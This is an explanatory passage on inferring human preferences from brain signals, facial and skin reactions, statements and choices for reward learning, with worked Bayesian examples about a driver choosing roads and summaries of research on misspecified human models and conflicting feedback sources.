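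When people press the wrong key in a fast task, electrodes on the scalp pick up a negative voltage change within about a tenth of a second, followed by a positive one. Researchers call these error-related potentials. The early change can occur even when people don't realize they have made a mistake, while the later one is more closely tied to noticing it. Similar signals appear when people watch a machine do something wrong, which makes them useful for correcting robots.

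The signal is small compared with the brain's other electrical activity, so psychologists usually average it over many trials, but a robot has to respond to a single trial. Ferrez and Millán (2008) had people direct a simulated interface that sometimes moved the wrong way, and their software correctly classified roughly four in five individual moves.

At that accuracy, a larger share of the detector's warnings are false when errors are rare. Suppose a robot makes a mistake on one move in ten, and the detector is right 80% of the time on both good and bad moves. Out of 100 moves, it will flag 8 of the 10 mistakes and 18 of the 90 correct moves, so fewer than a third of its warnings will be right. Repeated moves can give stronger evidence. If the robot makes the same move three times and the detector flags it each time, the chance that the move is wrong rises to 88%, assuming the detector's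 mistakes are independent.

Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues (2017) used these signals to correct a robot in real time as it chose between two objects. When the robot misread the person's first response and reacted wrongly, the person's brain produced a second error signal. They found that using this second signal could greatly improve detection. An agent in training can also treat each detected error signal as a penalty and learn to avoid the actions that provoke it.

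Optical brain imaging shines near-infrared light through the skull to measure changes in blood oxygen. Santaniello and colleagues (2025) used it to record people as they interacted with a robot arm and two video games, then trained software to judge from the recordings how well the agent was performing. The software did better than chance, but was much less accurate when it had to distinguish three levels of performance instead of two. Blood flow takes several seconds to respond, so the method is better suited to judging a stretch of behavior than to identifying which action went wrong.

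Brain signals are evidence about the process behind a policy, but they need interpreting. An error-related potential shows that something conflicted with what the person intended or expected. That conflict may come from a false belief, just as a decision to take the wheel may. For example, a passenger who thinks the fast road is closed may produce a clear error signal when a self-driving car turns onto it. A passenger who is merely surprised by a better route might produce a similar signal.

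The evidence is strongest for slips. If a driver means to take the fast road but misses the exit, the signal may appear before they say anything or turn around. The signal fits an unintended action, and it would be odd in a driver who chose the slow road because of the river.

### Faces, skin and arousal

Facial reactions are easier to record than brain activity. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) filmed people watching an agent play a game with known rewards. They trained a model to map the viewers' reactions to those rewards, then applied it to new reactions to judge which behavior was better, including in a robot sorting task.

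That link may not hold elsewhere. A person may smile because they are pleased, embarrassed or being polite. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett et al., 2019) reviews the evidence and concludes that people often feel an emotion without making the expected face, and often make the face without feeling the emotion.

Skin conductance rises when people sweat slightly, which happens when they are excited, frightened or concentrating hard. It therefore shows how aroused someone is, but not whether they like what is happening. OASST-ETC recorded skin conductance along with gaze, but compared preferred and rejected answers using only the reading measurements.

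Neuroscientists call the general problem reverse inference. Temptation usually raises arousal, but other things do too, so an observer can't reliably infer temptation from arousal alone. Suppose a driver's skin conductance rises on 80% of the mornings when the bakery tempts them and on 50% of other mornings, perhaps because of traffic. If the driver is tempted on a quarter of mornings, a rise in skin conductance increases the probability of temptation only from 25% to 35%. The observer needs to know how often the signal appears without the mental state, and that rate can change between situations.

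### Wanting without liking

The distinction between wanting and liking might provide a more specific sign of temptation. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues found that the two depend on partly separate brain systems. Rats that have lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain still lick their lips when they taste sugar, but they no longer make any effort to eat. Stimulating some brain circuits makes rats eat more, though they don't appear to enjoy the food more. Berridge and Terry Robinson used this distinction to explain addiction, in which people may crave a drug intensely while enjoying it less and less.

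If the driver feels a strong pull toward the bakery but shows little pleasure in the pastry, that would fit temptation better than an ordinary fondness for pastry. We can't tell the two apart from the driver's choice, because a tempted driver and one who is fond of pastry both stop. The speed of the decision doesn't help either, since wanting makes people act quickly whether or not they will enjoy the result.

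Liking is hard to measure in people. Researchers can watch a rat's mouth for signs of pleasure, but they have to infer a driver's pleasure from the driver's face, self-report or brain scan, and the objections above apply to each of these. Liking also isn't the same as what a person values. A marathon runner may hate the last ten kilometers and still be right to finish. Treating wanting without liking as an error assumes that the purpose of the choice is pleasure, which is a reasonable normative assumption about eating pastry but a poor one about running a marathon.

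A driver who craves the pastry and enjoys it may still wish every evening that they hadn't stopped for it. Their wanting and liking agree, but both conflict with a plan to eat healthily or be on time, which neither signal measures.

### Errors that leave no trace

Gaze can reveal inattention because an observer can record when a person looks away, and error-related potentials can reveal slips that the person notices. Using wanting and liking to detect temptation in everyday choices is still speculative.

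A false belief usually leaves no distinctive signal. A driver who wrongly thinks the fast road is closed can look at both routes, choose calmly and feel satisfied on arrival. If the driver never looks at the road report, gaze data may show why the belief has lasted, but the observer has to learn about the belief some other way.

Limited planning is similar, because nothing seems wrong to a driver who hasn't thought past the third turn. Gaze might help if the whole route is on a screen and the driver looks only at the beginning, but it can't show how far ahead they are thinking when they drive from memory.

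Context effects are even harder to detect. Gaze could show that the driver read the hour-long route at the top of the list before choosing the forty-minute one, but it would not show whether the first time made the second seem short. A careful driver comparing all the options would read the hour-long route too.

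## Combining several kinds of evidence

A driver's false belief about a road seldom shows in their eyes or skin, but they may mention it to a passenger, and may change roads when they learn the truth. The remark and the change of roads could each have several causes. An observer who has both can often narrow down the causes much further than with either alone.

### Two signals and three explanations

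Suppose an observer assigns probabilities to three explanations for why a driver keeps taking the slow road. The driver may like the river beside it (0.4), may wrongly believe that the fast road is closed (0.3), or may want to save time but never think of the fast road (0.3). All three predict the driving equally well, so seeing the driver take the slow road on more mornings won't change the probabilities.

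A passenger then asks about the route, and the driver says the fast road is closed. The passenger replies that it reopened in spring, and the driver takes it the next morning. After each signal, the observer multiplies the probability of each explanation by the chance of that signal if the explanation is true, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

| Explanation | Prior | Chance of saying "closed" | Probability after the statement | Chance of switching once told | Probability after the switch |
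| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likes the river | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Thinks the fast road is closed | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.87 | 0.9 | 0.94 |
| Never thinks of the fast road | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.05 |

For the false belief, 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9 is 0.216. The three products add up to 0.230, so the final probability is 0.94.

From the switch alone, the observer would have assigned a 49% probability to a false belief and 44% to the driver never having thought of the fast road, because the passenger's news also reminds a forgetful driver that the road exists. The switch is mainly evidence against a preference for the river, while the statement separates the other two explanations.

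### An explanation that no signal can remove

We can add a mirror image of the driver with the false belief. This driver wants to arrive as late as possible, always picks the road that serves that goal worst, and means the opposite of anything they say about what they want. They also think the fast road is closed, and expect it to take an hour because they would have to turn back. An hour would suit them best, so they take the forty-minute road. When they learn that the fast road takes only thirty minutes, it becomes their worst option and they switch to it. The mirror image therefore says "closed" and changes roads exactly as often as the original driver.

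Suppose the observer divides the original probability of 0.3 into 0.27 for the ordinary driver and 0.03 for the mirror image. After both signals, these become 0.85 and 0.09. Both have roughly tripled as the other explanations became less likely, but the odds between them are still 9 to 1. If the observer had divided the 0.3 evenly, each would end at 0.47, and the observer wouldn't know whether to help the driver save time or waste it.

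The data made the river unlikely, but the odds of 9 to 1 came entirely from the prior. They reflect a normative assumption that people mostly pursue what they want and mean what they say. Adding gaze or later regret wouldn't help, because the mirror image can reverse the meaning of those signals too. Most reward-learning systems leave out the mirror image, which amounts to giving it a prior of zero.

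### When one motive drives two signals

The calculation multiplied the chance of the statement by the chance of the switch. That is correct only if, for a driver of a given kind, making the statement doesn't make the switch any more or less likely.

Suppose the 5% of river lovers who say "closed" do so because they want to seem practical. The same wish would make them take the fast road once the passenger has told them it is open. Multiplying 0.05 by 0.1 gives a 0.5% chance that a river lover says "closed" and then takes the fast road, but the true chance is 5%. Although each number in the table was right on its own, using the correct figure for the combination raises the final probability that the driver likes the river from 1% to 8%.

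Treating statements as independent evidence causes a larger error when they are repeated. A driver with the false belief is 16 times as likely to say "closed" as one who loves the river. An observer who hears it on five mornings and multiplies the odds by 16 each time will shift them by a factor of about a million. But if the driver says it for the same reason every morning, the five statements may provide little more evidence than one.

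Jeon and colleagues extend reward-rational choice to several kinds of feedback by multiplying the likelihoods, which assumes that the signals are independent given the reward. A false belief breaks this assumption because it can affect several signals without being part of the reward. A driver who thinks the fast road is closed will take the slow one, grab the wheel when a self-driving car heads for the fast one, and choose the slow one on a questionnaire. A system that considers only rewards will count these as three separate pieces of evidence that the driver prefers the slow road. To avoid this, the system has to treat the belief as a separate unknown, as in the table, so somebody has to think of that belief beforehand.

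### Reliability differs between kinds of feedback

With a single source of evidence, getting the reliability parameter β wrong may do little harm. Behavior in the Boltzmann model depends only on β times the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that a wrong β for one demonstrator therefore just rescales the inferred reward. With two sources, β also determines how much weight each one gets.

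Suppose a driver cares only about time and must choose between two routes that differ by ten minutes. The driver picks the faster route 95% of the time on a questionnaire, but only 73% of the time at the wheel, where exits are easy to miss. These rates correspond to a β of 0.3 per minute for the questionnaire and 0.1 for driving. If a system uses 0.3 for both, it will treat a missed exit as equally strong evidence of the driver's preferences as a considered answer.

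Many systems use one value of β for everything, often 1. Ghosal and colleagues, who found that fitting β helped in their steering task, also tested the idea on simulated people. In one test, the people were short-sighted and gave too much weight to the most intense moments of an experience. On a scale where 0 is the best possible result and 1 is no better than acting at random, learning from their demonstrations with β set to 1 gave a regret of 0.37. Fitting β reduced it to 0.11, and using the true model of both biases reduced it to 0.05. Fitting β therefore removed most of the regret, even though no value of β describes such people correctly. It didn't help with simulated people who overestimated their chance of good outcomes.

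Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. If a driver who cares only about time misses an exit and loses ten minutes, a β of 0.3 puts the chance of that slip at about 1 in 20. With a β of 1, the chance is about 1 in 22,000, so a single slip could lead the system to infer that the driver doesn't care about time. Underestimating β slows learning, but Ghosal and colleagues prove that if the person never errs, the true reward still fits their choices at least as well as any other.

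Fitting β this way requires feedback on known rewards, which is practical in a grid world but harder to get in daily life. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six kinds of feedback, from ratings to corrections, and called for studies with people to measure how much noise each kind really contains.

When a system assumes the wrong noise level for one kind of feedback, other kinds can partly compensate. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) infer a single reward from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and "stop" signals, each with its own observation model. In two of their grid worlds, they made one kind of feedback noisier or differently calibrated than the system assumed. The table shows how much of its original performance the system kept.

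| Feedback with the wrong model | Using only that feedback | Using all four kinds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons | 79% and 25% | 90% and 90% |
| Demonstrations | 19% and 10% | 38% and 50% |
| Ratings | 72% and 51% | 100% and 100% |
| Stops | 35% and 22% | 100% and 90% |

Demonstrations are the exception, even though the system had only one demonstration, alongside 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stop signals. This is probably because a demonstration counts as a choice at every step, so a system that overestimates its reliability can go wrong at many steps. All the feedback was simulated, and most of the errors were random. Baur and colleagues leave systematic human biases to future work. If a bias affected all four kinds of feedback in the same direction, none of them could correct it.

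### How much a wrong model matters

Nobody has a perfect model of how people's wants lead to their actions, so it matters whether small mistakes in the model lead to small mistakes in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one encouraging result about this.

The discouraging result covers tasks with continuous actions, such as turning a wheel by any angle. For any dataset, a person could differ from the assumed model by as little as we like, and the system could still get their reward badly wrong. The researchers construct this hypothetical person by changing the probabilities of the actions in the dataset and no others. Real people are unlikely to behave this way.

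The encouraging result is that, under a further condition, the expected squared error in the reward is at most

(2/c) × the average divergence between the person's behavior and the model's,

where c is larger when behavior responds more sharply to the reward. Roughly, the condition is that making an option better never makes people turn away from it. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, better chocolate shouldn't lead them to choose vanilla. This usually sounds safe, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem where it fails.

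They also tested the idea with ten people playing Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game from the study of false beliefs. They trained a program to imitate the players, including their mistakes, and then inferred where the imitator was trying to land. For this they used models of its play that ranged from near-perfect play to the imitator's actual behavior. The closer the model was to the imitator, the smaller the error in the inferred landing site.

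This is a good reason to keep improving a model that is roughly right. It doesn't help with the mirror image, because the proof assumes that the correct model leaves only one possible reward. An observer also can't check the bound from behavior alone, because the bound compares the person and the model at the person's true reward, which the observer is trying to find.

Interpreting behavior with a badly wrong model of the person can be worse than having no data. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with systematic biases and found that treating them as Boltzmann-rational could give worse results than ignoring their behavior and keeping the prior. In one example, a person heads for a nearby reward because they can't see far enough ahead to notice a larger one. An observer using the Boltzmann model would conclude that the larger reward isn't worth much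 to them, and would grow more confident with each further trip. Assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength often worked much better.

Errors can help an observer infer what people want if the observer models those errors correctly. Chan and colleagues simulated drivers changing lanes in traffic, each with one of four possible rewards. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their reward, so the observer assigned the true reward a probability of about 25%, no better than guessing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead sometimes went off the road to overtake, but only if they cared a lot about speed. Observing these drivers raised the typical probability of the true reward to about 50%, because a mistake that only some people would make is evidence of what those people want.

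It can be especially damaging for a robot to be wrong about which options a person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive product because its flashy packaging kept them from judging the cheaper one on its merits. A robot that thinks the shopper compared both will infer that they value flashy packaging. In the most extreme cases, the person's choice is the worst, under their true reward, of the options the robot thinks they had, so the robot updates strongly toward the opposite reward.

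### When sources disagree

Suppose the driver says they care only about time but takes the slow road almost every morning. A system that learns from language may be nearly certain they want the fast road, while one that learns from behavior is nearly certain they want the river. At least one of the systems has a bad model of the driver.

Multiplying the likelihoods is no longer safe. Suppose someone who loves speed would make the statement with probability 0.9 and drive as observed with probability 0.001, and that these probabilities are reversed for someone who loves the river. For someone who dislikes traffic lights, both probabilities are 0.05. With equal priors, the dislike of traffic lights gets a posterior probability of 58%, although it explains neither signal well.

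Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, argue that a system should become less certain when its sources conflict. Their example is Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may have said "toast" to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily and give in to temptation. The researchers don't try to decide between these explanations. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, takes the two conflicting reward functions and builds a range of rewards between them:

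1. Pick a random share b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of behavior in which a share b comes from an agent pursuing the first reward and the rest from an agent pursuing the second.
3. Use inverse reinforcement learning to find one reward that would produce the whole mixture.
4. Repeat with new values of b to get a distribution over rewards.

Where the two original rewards lead to the same behavior, so does every reward in the distribution. The researchers also prove that pursuing any reward in the distribution does at least as well, by the person's true reward, as pursuing the worse of the two originals. This guarantee is modest, but they show that no stronger one is possible.

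The distribution over rewards is more useful than an average. In another of their examples, Alice says she wants the shortest flight but has usually bought cheap ones. The options are nine hours for $1, five hours for $2, two hours for $6 and one hour for $9. Averaging the two rewards would select the five-hour flight without indicating any uncertainty. A system that kept the whole distribution could detect that any of the four flights might be right and ask her before booking.

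In a toy kitchen environment, the standard method makes dough, which is needed for both cake and toast. A more cautious variant, which allows each part of each reward to be wrong separately, leaves the flour alone in case the person wanted pasta. This variant is safer if both sources are partly wrong, but it gets less done. Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between the sources is also a problem, because if both favor the same bad behavior, their main method will treat it as settled.

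Some conflicts come from the observation model rather than the person. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen and Zheng (2026) compared what 1,396 people said they valued in AI answers with their ratings of 29,347 answers. People who said a quality mattered to them favored models that others perceived as strong on it, but not answers that scored higher on automatic text measures of it. An observer who used only the text measures might have concluded that people don't know what they want.

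AI systems don't yet respond consistently when people's choices conflict with their written preferences. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people conveyed their preferences to an AI better through choices than through written descriptions, and the advantage was largest for people whose choices showed more behavioral effects. When the two conflicted, Claude followed the written description 67% of the time and GPT followed it 49% of the time.

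Later theoretical work often models each source as making its own kind of error. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) assumes that each source's preferences follow a distorted version of the true reward, with a limit on the total distortion. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) lets a person's reliability vary with context and even become negative, which means the person tends to choose the worse answer.

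Negative reliability brings back the mirror image. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, learn one shared reward R and a trust value α for each expert, where

P(expert prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × [R(A) − R(B)])).

The system learns from experts with positive α, ignores those near zero and reverses the answers of those below zero. But changing the sign of R and of every α leaves all the probabilities the same, so the data can't show which experts are reliable. The researchers assume that reliable experts outnumber those who systematically give wrong answers. Training starts with equal trust in every expert, so the majority determines the sign. In synthetic tests with a reliable majority, the system chose the right sign about 99% of the time. If most commuters wrongly believed that the fast road was closed, the same method could learn to reverse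 the answers of the few who knew it was open.

### Choosing the next question

An observer can often choose which evidence to collect. The usual rule is to ask the question expected to reveal the most about the reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) calculates this as the uncertainty about the answer, minus the uncertainty that would remain on average if the reward were known. Without the subtraction, the rule could favor confusing questions, whose answers are hard to predict but reveal little about what the person wants.

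Jeon and colleagues apply the rule to whole types of feedback, and note that it can also account for how much of the person's time each type takes. In their tests, demonstrations were the best choice at the start and comparisons were better for fine-tuning. Ghosal and colleagues found that the best type also depends on how reliable the person is. When people are unreliable, comparisons can reveal more than demonstrations, because a person giving a demonstration has many uninformative options to choose from, while a comparison can be limited to two informative ones. A system with the wrong β may therefore request the wrong type of feedback as well as misinterpret the feedback it gets.

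These methods measure information about the reward and take the person's reliability as given, so they can miss the error. Suppose the observer sees a 10% chance that the driver likes the river, a 45% chance that the driver wants to save time but thinks the fast road is closed, and a 45% chance that the driver wants to save time but never thinks of the fast road. The observer can ask whether the view is worth ten extra minutes. A driver who likes the river would say yes 90% of the time, and the others would say yes 10% of the time. Or the observer can ask whether the fast road is open, with the same chances of hearing "closed" as before. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds.

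| Question | Information about the reward | Information about which explanation is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Is the view worth ten minutes?" | 0.21 bits | 0.21 bits |
| "Is the fast road open?" | 0.05 bits | 0.48 bits |

The question about the road is better for finding out what help a driver needs, although the usual rule would choose the question about the view. The driver with the false belief and the one who never thinks of the fast road want the same thing, but the first needs to be told the truth once, while the second may need a reminder every morning.

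Some work moves in this direction by treating the people who give feedback, called teachers, as partly unknown. Hosseini and colleagues describe a method by Barnett and colleagues that chooses which teacher to ask when each teacher's reliability is known, and later work by Freedman and colleagues that also learns about the teachers. Extending this from reliability to particular errors would require a list of possible errors and an observation model for each.

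The ordinary driver and the mirror image are equally likely to give any particular answer to a question, so every question has zero expected information for telling them apart.
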